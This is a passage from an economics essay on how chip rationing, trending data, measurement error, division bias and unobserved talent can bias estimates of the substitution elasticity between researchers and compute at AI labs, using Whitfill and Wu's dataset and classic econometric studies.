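A chip shortage can bias estimates of σ downward. If a new chip halves the list price of an operation, the price of researchers relative to compute doubles, and a lab with a σ of 1.5 would like to raise its compute per researcher 2.8-fold. If deliveries allow an increase of only 50%, a regression on list prices would estimate σ at 0.58, which wrongly suggests that researchers and compute are complements.

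Late delivery works in the same direction when prices jump, because the lab's compute still reflects last year's price. Malikov, Zhao and Zhang (2022), in *A System Approach to Structural Identification of Production Functions with Multi-Dimensional Productivity*, treat capital as an input that firms must choose a period ahead, and apply the static condition only to inputs that firms can adjust freely. Labs could not freely adjust their GPUs in 2026. In *The Great GPU Shortage*, SemiAnalysis found that half the providers it asked had sold out of Nvidia's older Hopper chips, and that all capacity due to come online until August or September was already booked. A delay matters less if prices change at a steady rate, because compute per researcher then trails by the same amount every year and the constant absorbs the gap.

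In 2026, however, list prices rose along with scarcity, which reverses the sign. The hourly rent of an H100 fell from $3.00 in early 2023 to about $1.85 in late 2025, then recovered to about $2.40 by March 2026, according to the investment firm Apollo (2026). Tunguz (2026) reported in April that the rent of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips had risen from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour in two months, and quoted OpenAI's finance chief on projects the company had dropped because "we don't have enough compute". Dwarkesh's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* says spot prices have risen more than 40% since February and argues that this probably understates what labs have to pay.

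If the list price rises by 40% while the true cost doubles, a lab with a σ of 0.5 cuts its compute per researcher by 29%. Estimating σ from the list price then gives 1.03, which overstates substitution. Anyone who extends the dataset to 2026 will have to account for this error. For 2014 to 2024, the usual conclusion that rationing pushes estimates toward complementarity is more plausible, because the price of an operation fell over those years and the scramble for chips came near the end of the period.

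Bulk discounts and partnerships have the opposite effect from rationing. If the largest buyers got steadily better terms as compute became cheaper, m fell while p rose, which pushes the estimate toward substitution. A reader of the paper's earlier online version cited Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic as a case where a lab may not have bought compute at market prices. The authors agreed that discounts could bias the estimate of σ and said they lacked data on how Nvidia prices large orders.

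Hiring costs also push estimates toward substitution. A lab that doubles or triples its staff every year must recruit people and take experienced researchers away from their work to train them. 宁 gives a median tenure of 0.8 years for researchers at Anthropic. Recorded wages omit much of this hiring cost, so as growth accelerates, labs choose more compute per researcher than wages seem to justify. If the measured relative price rises tenfold and the hidden cost of hiring adds another 50%, a true σ of 0.8 appears as 0.94. To turn a true σ of 1 into 2.58, the hidden cost would have to multiply by 38 for every tenfold rise in the measured price, which is more than onboarding could explain. The published regressions do not include the suggested control for the previous year's headcount.

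### Spending and marginal value

The same reader doubted that labs were minimizing costs at list prices. The reader guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its research output by 1.5, while doubling its GPUs would multiply it by 1.18. These guesses imply elasticities of 0.58 and 0.24, so a cost-minimizing lab would spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute. The reader put the actual spending ratio at 0.28, about one-ninth of the cost-minimizing ratio.

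Assuming a σ other than the Cobb–Douglas value of 1 wouldn't solve this puzzle, because the underlying rule holds for any production function with constant returns. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* derives that rule: at the cheapest mix of inputs, an input's share of spending equals the percentage gain in effort from 1% more of that input.

Whitfill replied that OpenAI reportedly spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. These figures make the ratio of salaries to compute 0.7 and cut the mismatch to about 3.6, though they compare one company's spending with guesses about another's output. The 3.6 is also uncertain because Denain and Wu's breakdown implies that OpenAI spent about $4.7 billion that year on research and development compute other than final training runs. If all of that counts as research compute, the ratio falls to 0.15 and the mismatch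 grows to about 17. The salary figure also excludes stock, and including it would shrink the mismatch.

Perhaps the guesses about output are wrong and the labs are right. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that even when firms don't optimize fully, their spending reflects what they believe each input contributes. On this view, labs spend heavily on chips because they think extra experiments are worth more than the reader supposed. The labs know more about their own research than outsiders do, but they also buy chips to earn revenue and secure future supply, so their spending reflects those beliefs only imperfectly.

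If the reader's guesses are roughly right, labs employ fewer researchers than list prices would justify. This would happen if hiring were harder than wages reflect, or if compute costs labs less than the rental rate. Rationing of GPUs would have the opposite effect, leading labs to employ more researchers than list prices would justify.

A constant mismatch would not bias the estimate of σ. As a bad case, suppose there was no mismatch at first and it grew to a factor of 9 while the relative price rose a hundredfold. The estimate would then be 1.48 times the true σ, so the raw-compute estimate of 2.58 would correspond to a true value of 1.75. The true value would be 2.0 if the final mismatch were a factor of 3.6, and 1.6 if it were 17. Frictions of this size could account for a good part of the estimate, but they would not bring it below 1.

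### Local wages as an instrument

*Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable Than Commonly Thought*, a meta-analysis of 729 estimates from 76 studies, finds systematically larger elasticities of substitution when the estimation method ignores endogeneity. This is only weak evidence about estimates for AI labs, because the inputs there are researchers and compute rather than skilled and unskilled workers.

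The standard remedy is an instrument, a variable that affects the input ratio only by changing the relative price. Whitfill and Wu use the local wage for skilled labor in each lab's area, adjusted for exchange rates. They predict each lab's relative price from this wage, then use the predicted price in the regression. If wages in London rise because its banks are hiring, DeepMind has to raise pay for reasons unrelated to its research. Whitfill and Wu argue that broad wage trends in one place are unlikely to change a global AI company's technology over a short period.

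| | Raw compute | Frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| σ, ordinary regression | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| σ, with the instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Clustered standard error, with the instrument | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| First-stage F | 124.9 | 9.9 |

The first-stage F measures how strongly the instrument predicts the relative price after controlling for the other variables. Economists traditionally want it above 10. The raw-compute version's F is well above 10, and the other version's is just below. The instrumented estimate of 0.13 is at least a possible value of σ, unlike the ordinary estimate of −0.10. But a weak instrument tends to pull its estimate toward the ordinary one, so the similarity of the two provides little reassurance.

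An instrument must be uncorrelated with u as well as strongly correlated with p. With z for the local wage, the bias becomes cov(u, z)/cov(p, z). If local wages rise when labs' demand for compute rises, z is correlated with u, and the instrument has the same problem as the price it replaces.

AI companies hire from the same pool as other technology firms and bid up pay across it, so enthusiasm for scaling may well affect skilled wages more broadly. In China, where DeepSeek recruits, 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* describes the acceptable salary for an ordinary algorithm researcher rising from over 1 million yuan to over 2 million in a year. Those figures are for AI pay after the sample ended, and a broad index of skilled wages would move less. But if enthusiasm for scaling affects such an index at all, it biases the estimate toward substitution, as in the ordinary regression.

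In Raval's manufacturing study, by comparison, the local wage is the variable that may be endogenous. He was concerned that productive areas pay more, which would bias his estimate of σ upward, so he used instruments for the local wage. These included climate and terrain, since people accept lower pay to live somewhere pleasant, and national industry shocks that hit some areas harder than others. With these instruments, he estimated σ at about 0.3 to 0.6, close to his results without them. Formal tests rejected the validity of the climate and terrain instruments in every census year, though he judged the departures small.

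Raval also had 722 local labor markets to compare in any one year. Whitfill and Wu's fixed effects remove the permanent wage gaps between London, San Francisco and Hangzhou, the kind of variation Raval used. That leaves only the changes in each city's wages over time. Some of this variation is useful, such as when a fall in the pound makes London staff cheaper in dollars, but much of it is probably just wages rising year after year.

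The first-stage results fit that suspicion. Local wages predict the relative price extremely well, even though most of its movement came from cheaper chips, which local wages did not cause. Two series that both rise over time would produce this result. When Whitfill and Wu add training compute, which also rose over the decade, the first-stage F-statistic drops from 124.9 to 9.9, as it would if the instrument's strength came largely from the shared trend.

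## Shared industry trends

Like local wages, the other variables in the dataset trend over time. All four labs rented chips in much the same market, so compute got cheaper for all of them, and their training runs and headcounts grew almost every year. As a result, Whitfill and Wu's 27 observations are much like those of one lab followed for ten years. DeepMind's 11 years alone give nearly the same estimates as all four labs together.

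Firm fixed effects do not remove changes over time that the labs share. Year effects, a separate constant for each year, would absorb anything that affected every lab equally that year, but the published regressions do not include them.

Adding year constants would leave little to estimate from. DeepMind is the only lab in the data for 2014 and 2015, so the constants for those years would fit its observations exactly, and neither year would help estimate σ. From 2016 to 2021, only the gap between DeepMind and OpenAI would remain. Judging by the years of data for each lab, 25 lab-years minus 11 year constants and 3 lab constants leave 11 independent comparisons.

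Year effects would remove the fall in chip prices, which is the clearest movement in the data. The estimate of σ would then depend on differences between labs, such as whether OpenAI's cloud provider cut its rates faster than DeepMind's. Whitfill and Wu guessed which chips each lab was using, and they have pay from company accounts for two labs at once only from 2016 to 2018, so σ would be estimated largely from guesswork.

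### Why two rising series fit so well

A regression of one growing series on another usually fits well, whether or not one causes the other. The classic demonstration is *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* (Granger and Newbold, 1974), which generated pairs of unrelated random walks (series in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step) and regressed one on the other. With 50 values per series, the standard test found a significant relationship in about 75 of 100 trials, when it should have found one in about 5. With five unrelated explanatory series instead of one, the share rose to 96%.

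In the standard test, an estimate is significant if the ratio of the estimate to its standard error is above about 2. Granger and Newbold calculated that the threshold should be 11.2 for random walks of this length. Whitfill and Wu's raw-compute estimate has a ratio of 7.6. The comparison is loose because Whitfill and Wu's standard errors allow for correlation within labs and their series are shorter. But in the simulations, 19 of the 100 unrelated pairs had a ratio above 7.

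Steady growth makes the problem worse. If the logarithms of two series grow by 0.90 and 0.35 a year, regressing the first on the second gives a slope of 0.90/0.35, or about 2.6, even if the two are unrelated. *Spurious Regression* (Ventosa-Santaulària, 2009), a survey of this literature, reports that the share of variation explained approaches 100% as such series lengthen. The survey also covers *Random walks with drifts* (Entorf, 1997), which finds the same problem in regressions with fixed effects. Using an unrelated instrument that also trends does not solve the problem.

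Prices may still have affected what labs bought. If relative prices drive the mix of inputs, the two series should rise together, and a regression on their levels can be very accurate. Economists test for such a link by checking whether the regression's errors keep returning to zero or drift away from it. Antràs (2004), in *Is the U.S. Aggregate Production Function Cobb-Douglas?*, ran these tests on about 50 years of US data, and the result changed with a technical choice about lags. Whitfill and Wu have at most 11 years of data for any lab.

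Granger and Newbold recommended also running the regression on year-to-year changes. They cited a study of British consumption from 1947 to 1962 in which the explanatory variables explained 99% of the variation in levels and none in changes. Whitfill and Wu do not report such a regression, but anyone could run it on their posted data. The result would be hard to interpret because measured research compute stays flat in years without a major model and then jumps, so its changes mostly reflect release dates.

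### Adding productivity to the formula

Even if prices did influence the labs' choices, other trends may have changed the input ratio at the same time. The CES formula can include them. Let A_K be the amount of useful work that one unit of research compute does, and A_L the amount that one researcher does, both relative to a base year. Research effort is then

F = [γ(A_K K)^ρ + (1 − γ)(A_L L)^ρ]^(1/ρ).

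As before, a cost-minimizing lab sets the ratio of prices equal to the ratio of marginal products:

w/r = [(1 − γ)/γ] × (A_L/A_K)^ρ × (K/L)^(1/σ).

Raising both sides to the power σ, using σρ = σ − 1 and taking logarithms gives

ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/r) + (σ − 1) ln(A_K/A_L).

The last term mirrors the one for more productive researchers in the previous section, and it vanishes if σ is 1.

A regression on prices alone leaves out the last term. Suppose ln(A_K/A_L) moves by δ for each unit that ln(w/r) moves (a new use of the letter, which stood for a pay rule in the previous section). The estimated slope is then σ + (σ − 1)δ, so

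estimated σ − 1 = (true σ − 1)(1 + δ).

The formula shows how far the estimate lies from 1, and on which side:

| δ | Estimate if true σ is 0.7 | Estimate if true σ is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.85 | 1.25 |
| −1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| −2 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

If δ is above 0, the estimate exaggerates how strongly the inputs complement or replace each other. If δ is between −1 and 0, the estimate is closer to 1 than the true value is. If δ is below −1, complements look like substitutes and vice versa.

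The postwar US economy illustrates the case where δ is close to −1. Between 1948 and 1998, capital per worker rose steadily while the shares of income going to capital and labor barely changed. Antràs showed that, in such data, a regression that ignores biased technical change will produce an estimate of σ near 1, whatever its true value. When he let the efficiency of capital and labor grow at different constant rates, most of his estimates fell to between 0.6 and 0.9. Labor's efficiency had grown about 3% a year faster than capital's.

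At AI labs, δ cannot equal −1, because spending on compute rose relative to wages. Whether δ is above or below −1 determines whether compute and labor are substitutes or complements.

### Why the two specifications disagree

Whitfill and Wu's frontier-experiments model is a special case of the formula with productivity terms. It counts x × K/T experiments, where x is again the benefit of extrapolating from small runs. This is the same as setting A_K to x/T and A_L to 1. With x fixed, the last term becomes (1 − σ) ln T plus a constant, which gives their second equation. The raw-compute model sets both productivity terms to 1. The two models therefore share a production function and a theory of how labs behave, and differ only in their assumptions about the trend in compute's productivity.

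Some round numbers show how much that assumption matters. Suppose the relative price of a researcher grows by 0.35 a year in logs, or about 42%, and compute per researcher grows by 0.90, or about 2.5-fold. Spending on compute relative to wages then grows by the difference, 0.55. Subtracting ln(w/r) from both sides of the equation with productivity terms gives

ln(rK/wL) = constant + (σ − 1)[ln(w/r) + ln(A_K/A_L)].

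If ln(A_K/A_L) grows by a each year, it follows that

σ − 1 = 0.55/(0.35 + a).

If productivity has no trend, σ is 2.6. If algorithms double the useful work from each operation every 8 months, a is 1.04 and σ is 1.4. If training compute grows about fourfold a year (1.4 in logs) and experiments have to grow at the same rate to stay useful, a is −1.4 and σ is 0.5.

The published estimates also imply growth rates of their own. If every series followed a steady trend, and if the 0.89 in the appendix came from the formula in the online discussion, the drop from 2.58 to 0.89 means that the relative price grew by about 0.55 a year and compute per employee by about 1.41. The last column of this table uses those rates:

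| Trend in compute's productivity | σ with the round numbers | σ with the implied rates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Algorithms improve 2× a year | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Algorithms double every 8 months | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Algorithms improve 10× a year | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Algorithms improve 50× a year | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Useful experiments grow with training runs | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The 2×, 10× and 50× rates come from an Epoch AI newsletter whose author guesses that software progress cuts the training compute needed for a given capability by about 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×. The last row assumes that headcount grew by about 65% a year (0.5 in logs). If headcount doubled or tripled every year, as some estimates for 2023 to 2025 suggest, σ would be 0.6 to 0.7 with the round numbers and 0.4 to 0.6 with the implied rates.

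Faster algorithmic progress brings σ closer to 1 but can't take it below 1. Whitfill's correction from the online discussion left the quantity of compute unadjusted. With the round numbers, it would give a σ of 0.65, while the full correction gives 1.4.

The first row is above 1 and the last is below 1 because compute's share of spending rose. A rising share suggests a substitute if the input got cheaper relative to wages, as raw compute did, and a complement if it got more expensive, as frontier experiments did. Whitfill and Wu explain the disagreement the same way. Their actual estimate of −0.10 is lower than either figure in the last row because they left the coefficient on training compute free.

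The choice between the specifications therefore depends on how the size of a useful experiment changed as models grew. Whitfill and Wu keep x fixed, but labs may have become better at learning from small runs. With the round numbers, the inputs are complements if x grew by less than about 65% a year, and substitutes if it grew by more than about 2.9-fold a year. No possible σ fits the rates in between, because experiments would have become more expensive relative to researchers while labs ran more of them per researcher. A cost-minimizing lab would not do that unless something else had also changed.

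*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper that Epoch AI discusses, provides some evidence on small runs by comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A lab that ran only the smaller test would have chosen the right design but underestimated its advantage about fourfold. This single comparison cannot show whether x was rising.

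The same result complicates the rows for algorithms. If efficiency gains are larger in bigger runs, a rate measured on frontier models overstates the compute savings in small experiments. Whitfill and Wu argue that algorithmic progress cancels out for frontier experiments because it makes research runs and full training runs more effective in the same proportion. That holds only if the gains are equal at both scales and labs keep training larger models. A lab that stopped at a fixed model size could run more full-size experiments as its algorithms improved.

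### More years of the same data would not help

The equation can also be solved for the productivity trend. For any σ other than 1,

ln(A_K/A_L) = [ln(K/L) − constant − σ ln(w/r)]/(σ − 1).

For any σ, the formula gives a history of productivity that fits each year's data perfectly. With the round numbers, a σ of 0.5 requires compute's relative productivity to fall by 1.45 a year in logs, while a σ of 1.2 requires it to rise by 2.4. The first rate is close to what the assumption that experiments must grow with training runs implies, and the second is close to Epoch AI's best guess for software progress.

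This is the intuition behind the proof by Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978), in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change*, that time series alone cannot identify σ. A longer record of the same labs would not solve the problem. Estimating a single σ from such data requires an assumption about productivity. For example, Whitfill and Wu's raw-compute model assumes that compute's productivity relative to labor's did not change.

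A common alternative is to assume that the bias grows at a constant rate. The missing term is then a linear time trend, which the regression can control for by including the year as a variable. The regression estimates σ from the years in which relative prices rose faster or slower than usual. Antràs used this approach on half a century of US data. For the equation that relates capital per worker to relative prices, the counterpart of Whitfill and Wu's, his estimates ranged from 0.31 to 0.69 depending on the statistical technique. All of them imply that capital and labor are complements, but the highest is more than double the lowest.

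A constant rate of efficiency gains is hard to defend for AI labs. According to the research that Epoch AI discusses, most of the gains came from the move from LSTMs to Transformers and a later rebalancing of model size against training data. Such gains arrive in steps and are larger for larger training runs. A time trend would also leave the regression dependent on sudden price changes, such as those caused by the arrival of a new chip. Labs respond slowly to these changes, which pushes the estimate toward complementarity.

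León-Ledesma and colleagues proposed their joint method for estimating σ and the bias of technical change together. It worked best on normalized data, measured relative to a base period. Fitting the production function as well helps because output also provides information. If compute had become more productive, research should have sped up by more than the growth in inputs explains. But the method still requires assumptions about how productivity evolves, and León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2012) found that wrong ones can substantially bias the estimate of σ.

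Even for whole economies, estimates of σ tend to depend on the assumptions made about productivity. In a survey of earlier work, Oberfield and Raval list US estimates of 0.5 to 0.9 from studies that allow for biased technical change. Two well-known studies that do not control for it found 1.25 and 1.3 to 1.6. The two groups of estimates fall on opposite sides of 1, but the studies also used different data, so the gap does not measure the bias from omitting this control.

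### Eight orders of magnitude

A less formal argument for a high σ uses no regression. A reader of Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks pointed out that the compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while human research labor had grown by three or four. If the two were strong complements, one of them should have become nearly worthless, but labs still pay heavily for both.

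The CES formula shows how much this rules out. Take labor growth of 3.5 orders of magnitude, so that compute per researcher rose by a factor of about 30,000, and suppose that an extra 1% of either input adds equally to research effort today. This table shows how much more an extra 1% of compute would have added than an extra 1% of labor at the start of the period:

| σ | Compute's contribution relative to labor's, 13 years ago |
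|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 30,000 to 1 |
| 0.7 | about 85 to 1 |
| 0.9 | about 3 to 1 |

If σ were 0.7, hiring 10% more researchers in the early 2010s would have raised research effort by only about 0.1%. That is hard to believe, because small teams with a few graphics cards made major advances in that period. This is a strong argument against a σ of 0.5 or 0.7 for raw compute, but a weak one against 0.9.

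One reply was that compute also became far cheaper, so its quantity should have grown relative to labor at any σ above 0. This answers a claim based on quantities alone. But the reader had also argued that if raw compute and labor were complements, compute's share of labs' budgets should have fallen as chips got cheaper, and it rose. Both this argument and the raw-compute regression's estimate of 2.58 rely on that rise, and both assume that compute's productivity relative to labor's did not change.

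Under the frontier-experiments argument, that assumption is wrong. If the number of near-full-size experiments is what matters, that input has hardly grown and may have shrunk, because training runs grew at least as fast as research compute. One guess, published by Forethought, is that effective research labor grew only tenfold after allowing for duplicated work and declining average quality. At a σ of about 0.7, a tenfold rise in labor relative to experiments increases the importance of experiments relative to labor by a factor of about 2.5. Neither input becomes worthless, and compute's share of spending rises, which matches what happened.

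Forethought argued in a note that if near-full-size experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed as training runs outgrew the supply of compute. One reader objected that a lab with a growing budget could keep running hundreds of experiments at a thousandth of full size, so progress need not have slowed.

In one thought experiment, a lab has OpenAI's chips, but its staff think ten times more slowly and are no better than OpenAI's median employee. If experiments and labor are strong complements, extra compute would be almost useless to this lab, since its staff could not make full use of the chips they already had. Forethought's author found this implausible, because even slow researchers could automate searches over many designs and run every test at a larger scale.

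## Mismeasured inputs and unseen differences in talent

Once an analyst removes the shared trends, only small movements in prices and inputs remain, so errors in the data matter more. Whether an error biases the estimate of σ up or down depends on where it enters the regression.

### Random errors in prices, headcount and compute

Let V be the variance of the true log relative price, p, and E the variance of a random error, e (E no longer stands for experiments). Suppose the analyst has the right headcount and compute but the wrong price, perhaps because a salary website is out of date. The measured price is p + e, but the lab responded only to p. The slope is the covariance of σp with p + e, divided by the variance of p + e:

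estimated σ = σV/(V + E).

This shrinks the estimate toward 0, so it is always an error toward complementarity.

Headcount errors work differently when the wage is payroll divided by headcount, as it is for about half of Whitfill and Wu's lab-years. If the headcount is 10% too high, compute per employee comes out 9% too low, and so does the average wage. The same error appears on both sides:

measured ln(K/L) = constant + σp − e

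measured ln(w/r) = p − e

The slope is then

estimated σ = (σV + E)/(V + E),

a weighted average of the true σ and 1. In the other lab-years, a headcount error affects only the left-hand side.

Random errors in compute also stay on the left-hand side of the regression, where they make the estimated slope less precise but don't bias it. The loss of precision can be large, as Hamermesh showed with economists' salaries in *Why Do Fixed-Effects Models Perform So Poorly?* Estimates that compare people only with themselves over time are usually imprecise, but his became precise when the salaries came from error-free administrative records.

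With V = 1 and E = 0.25, the three cases look like this:

| Random error in | Estimate if true σ is 0.3 | Estimate if true σ is 2.58 |
|---|---|---|
| Price alone | 0.24 | 2.06 |
| Headcount, with wage = payroll/headcount | 0.44 | 2.26 |
| Compute alone | 0.30 | 2.58 |

A variance of 1, the round number used in the previous section, is about right for a relative price that grows 42% a year for ten years. But E = 0.25 is pessimistic, since it means that the data are typically wrong by a factor of about 1.6. If headcounts are typically off by 20%, E is 0.04 and a true σ of 2.58 is estimated as 2.52, so random error biases the estimate only slightly when the data cover a full decade of falling chip prices.

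Random errors in price and headcount also can't explain the frontier-experiments estimate of −0.10, because a positive σ stays positive when it is shrunk toward 0 or averaged with 1.

### Division bias

Labor economists call the headcount problem division bias. *The Relationship Between Wages and Weekly Hours of Work* (Borjas, 1980) studied how men's working hours respond to their wages, using a survey in which the wage was often weekly earnings divided by weekly hours. Someone who overstates his hours therefore appears to work longer at a lower wage, which biases the estimated response toward −1. For labs the bias is toward +1, because headcount is in the denominator on both sides of the regression.

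Among 1,561 men who worked no overtime, the estimated response was −0.038 and statistically significant. Among the 278 who had reported an hourly wage directly, so that earnings did not have to be divided by hours, it was +0.066 but not significant. When Borjas instead divided earnings by hours worked in the previous week and kept usual hours as the outcome, the response for the whole sample rose to +0.016. His figures imply that errors made up only about 18% of the variance in reported hours, yet that was enough to reverse the sign.

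The same method would work for AI labs. An analyst could divide payroll by a second, independent count of staff, perhaps from LinkedIn profiles, and keep PitchBook's count in the compute ratio. The errors in the wage and the compute ratio would then be unrelated, so the formula for an error in price alone would apply. If the true σ is below 1, it lies between this estimate and the one that uses PitchBook's count for both. In the example with a true σ of 0.3, the two estimates are 0.24 and 0.44. If both counts are equally noisy, the gap between the estimates equals E/(V + E), here 0.2, and dividing 0.24 by 1 − 0.2 recovers the true 0.3.

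Better compute data could introduce their own division bias. Whitfill and Wu count operations from a list of models, so errors in chip prices don't affect their measure of compute. An analyst who started from a lab's reported spending would have to divide it by the price of an operation to estimate compute. If that price were too high, compute per researcher and the relative price of labor would both come out too low, and the estimate of σ would again be biased toward 1.

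Whitfill and Wu's simulation of data errors leaves out the link between headcount and average pay, so its wider error bands do not account for division bias.

### Why fixed effects make errors worse

Griliches and Hausman (1986), in *Errors in Variables in Panel Data*, explained why comparing each firm only with itself often gives estimates that are too low. Fixed effects remove permanent differences between firms, which are mostly real, and keep the year-to-year noise. If half of V consists of permanent differences between labs, removing them cuts V from 1 to 0.5 but leaves E almost unchanged. A price error that shrank the estimate of σ by 20% before they were removed then shrinks it by a third.

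At AI labs, most of the variation in relative prices comes from chips getting cheaper over time, so fixed effects alone remove little of it. Correcting for shared trends is riskier. Suppose the log relative price grows by an average of 0.35 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the analyst measures its level with an error that also has a standard deviation of 0.2. In a regression on ten years of levels, the error lowers the estimate of σ by 4%. In a regression on yearly changes that allows for steady growth, the estimate is only a third of the true σ, because the real variance is 0.04 and the noise variance is 0.08, since each change contains the errors of two years. With a headcount error of the same size, a true σ of 0.3 would come out as 0.77 and one of 2.58 as 1.53.

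Griliches and Hausman used this weakness to test for measurement error. The same errors bias estimates by different amounts over different spans of time, so comparing the estimates shows how large the errors are. Whitfill and Wu's raw-compute estimate falls from 2.58 to 1.49 when the sample starts in 2020, which is the direction price errors would push it. But if the relative price grew 42% a year at every lab, a typical error would have to be a factor of 1.8 to explain the whole drop, and the true σ would be about 3.4. Errors that large are hard to believe because DeepMind's wages come from its accounts.

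Measurement errors that persist from year to year cause less bias in estimates based on yearly changes than unrelated errors do. Griliches and Hausman give the example of a capital stock built up from twenty years of investment figures, where an error in one year's investment stays in the stock for two decades. In that case, the bias is a twentieth of what unrelated errors would cause.

Fixed effects can't absorb the 2019 switch in OpenAI's wage series from average employee pay to level III researcher pay. If a level III researcher earned 50% more than the average employee, the switch alone made measured wages jump that year. At the same growth rate as before, the jump would lower the σ estimated from OpenAI's nine years of data by about 16%.

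### Talent and headcount

Whitfill and Wu assume, for simplicity, that labor is homogeneous, so a new graduate and the inventor of a new architecture each count as one employee. The range of researchers' pay, which Epoch AI puts at around $50,000 a year for postdocs and over $30 million for superstars, is some evidence against this. However, Epoch AI calls it the "naive" explanation that the best-paid are simply far more able.

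Unseen talent acts like the rise in researchers' productivity discussed earlier. Suppose one lab's staff are q times as able as the average and are paid in proportion. If p is now the log price of a unit of ability relative to compute, counting heads instead of ability adds ln q to both sides:

measured ln(K/L) = constant + σp + ln q

measured ln(w/r) = p + ln q

These equations are the same as those for a headcount error, with the sign changed. In the regression, 100 researchers who are twice as able as average are equivalent to 200 average researchers whose lab reported only 100. The estimate of σ is again biased toward 1. If the variance of ln q is 0.25, a true σ of 0.3 is again estimated as 0.44, and a true σ of 2.58 as 2.26.

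The direction stays the same if pay only partly reflects ability. If doubling ability raises pay by 41% instead of 100%, the 0.3 becomes 0.38. But a premium that buys no extra ability raises the price of labor, so the lab should respond to it as it would to any other wage increase.

Firm fixed effects remove a permanent advantage in talent, such as a lab that has always been more selective than its rivals, but they don't remove changes in talent when researchers move between labs. For example, former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, in the middle of the sample. Suppose ten of a lab's 100 people are each worth ten ordinary researchers. If five of those ten leave for a lab with 100 ordinary researchers, each lab's headcount changes by 5%, but the first lab loses 26% of its research ability and the second gains 50%. Year effects would not remove these changes, since they run in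 opposite directions in the same year.

Average ability may also have fallen as labs grew. In that case q declines while the relative price rises, and the estimate of σ moves away from 1 instead of toward it. If average ability fell by 30% over a decade in which the relative price rose 33-fold, the estimate's distance from 1 would be about 10% too large. The raw-compute estimate of 2.58 would then correspond to a true σ of about 2.4.

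### When the ablest researchers get the most compute

An output regression doesn't need wage data, so it avoids division bias, but differences in talent can still bias it. Labs may give their best people the most chips, and good researchers prefer to work where chips are plentiful. Progress then comes partly from chips and partly from talent, which the data don't measure.

To see what this does to σ, suppose that teams with 10% more compute per head have researchers who are about 3% abler, or q = (K/L)^θ with θ = 0.3. Putting qL in place of L in the CES formula and expanding around today's mix gives

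apparent weight on compute = γ + θ(1 − γ)

apparent ρ = ρ × γ(1 − θ)/[γ + θ(1 − γ)].

If the true weight γ is 0.5, the estimated weight on compute is 0.65. The estimated ρ shrinks by almost half toward 0, the Cobb–Douglas case, so a true σ of 0.5 is estimated as 0.65 and a true σ of 2 as 1.37.

The inflated weight can matter as much as the error in σ. In the Cobb–Douglas case, where σ needs no correction, a thousandfold increase in labor multiplies research effort by 32 with the true weight and by 11 with the inflated one. An analyst using the inflated weight would therefore underestimate what automated researchers could do, even with the correct σ.

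Labor economists have long faced a similar problem in estimating how much schooling raises earnings, since able people may get more schooling. Griliches (1977), in *Estimating the Returns to Schooling*, pointed out that the bias need not be positive when people choose the schooling that suits them best. At labs, θ could likewise be negative if the ablest researchers can learn the same thing from fewer experiments and managers give the spare chips to everyone else. Compute would then look less productive than it is, and the estimate of σ would move away from 1. Researchers often complain that access to chips follows reputation, which suggests a positive θ, but nobody has published allocations by researcher.

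### Errors that drift

Random measurement errors average out to some extent, but any error that grows over time changes the estimated slope, because the relative price is also rising. At 42% annual growth, the log relative price rises by 3.5 over ten years.

The clearest case is equity pay in lab-years without company accounts. If salary's share of total compensation fell from the assumed 40% to 20% as stock grants grew, researchers' total pay doubled relative to the measured figure. The true log relative price then rose by 4.2 rather than the measured 3.5, so labs responded to a larger price change than the one measured. As a result, the estimate is 1.2 times the true σ and overstates substitutability. A true σ of 2.15 would appear as 2.58, and a true σ of 0.9 would appear as 1.08, which would make labor and compute look like substitutes when they are complements.

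Missing equity can't explain the whole raw-compute result, though. Uncounted pay would have to grow about 250-fold to turn a true σ of 1 into an estimate of 2.58. DeepMind's accounts, which report total spending on staff, give 2.30 on their own. That is lower than the estimate for all four labs, as expected if missing equity inflated the others, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

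The share of compute that goes to research could have drifted much further. By Epoch AI's estimate, about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to something other than final training runs. That makes the ratio of research to final-run compute 27 times what the one-third rule gives. If the rule was right in 2014 and the gap opened gradually, measured research compute grew far more slowly than actual research compute, and the raw-compute estimate is too low by 0.94, which would put the true σ at about 3.5. But early labs may have devoted even more of their compute to research, with many small projects and few large models. If the ratio of research to final-run compute fell threefold over the decade, the estimate is too high by 0.31.

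The frontier-experiments model reverses both of these directions, because experiments became more expensive relative to researchers while raw compute became cheaper. With the previous section's round numbers and the model's restriction imposed, σ is about 0.5. If research compute grew 27-fold more than the one-third rule implies, labs kept the number of experiments per researcher almost steady even as experiments became much more expensive. The true σ would then be only 0.16, so in this model the one-third rule overstates substitution.

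A changing mix of staff can bias the estimate in either direction, even in the raw-compute model. OpenAI has needed many more non-research staff since it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, and PitchBook's headcounts include them. Suppose researchers fell from 80% of a lab's staff to 40%, and earn twice as much as other staff. Compute per researcher then grew by twice the factor that compute per employee did, which biases the estimate toward complementarity. But average pay also fell by about 22% relative to researchers' pay, which biases it toward substitution. The two biases almost cancel for an estimate of 2.58, while an estimate of 0.9 would correspond to a true σ of 1.02.

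### Labor since 2025

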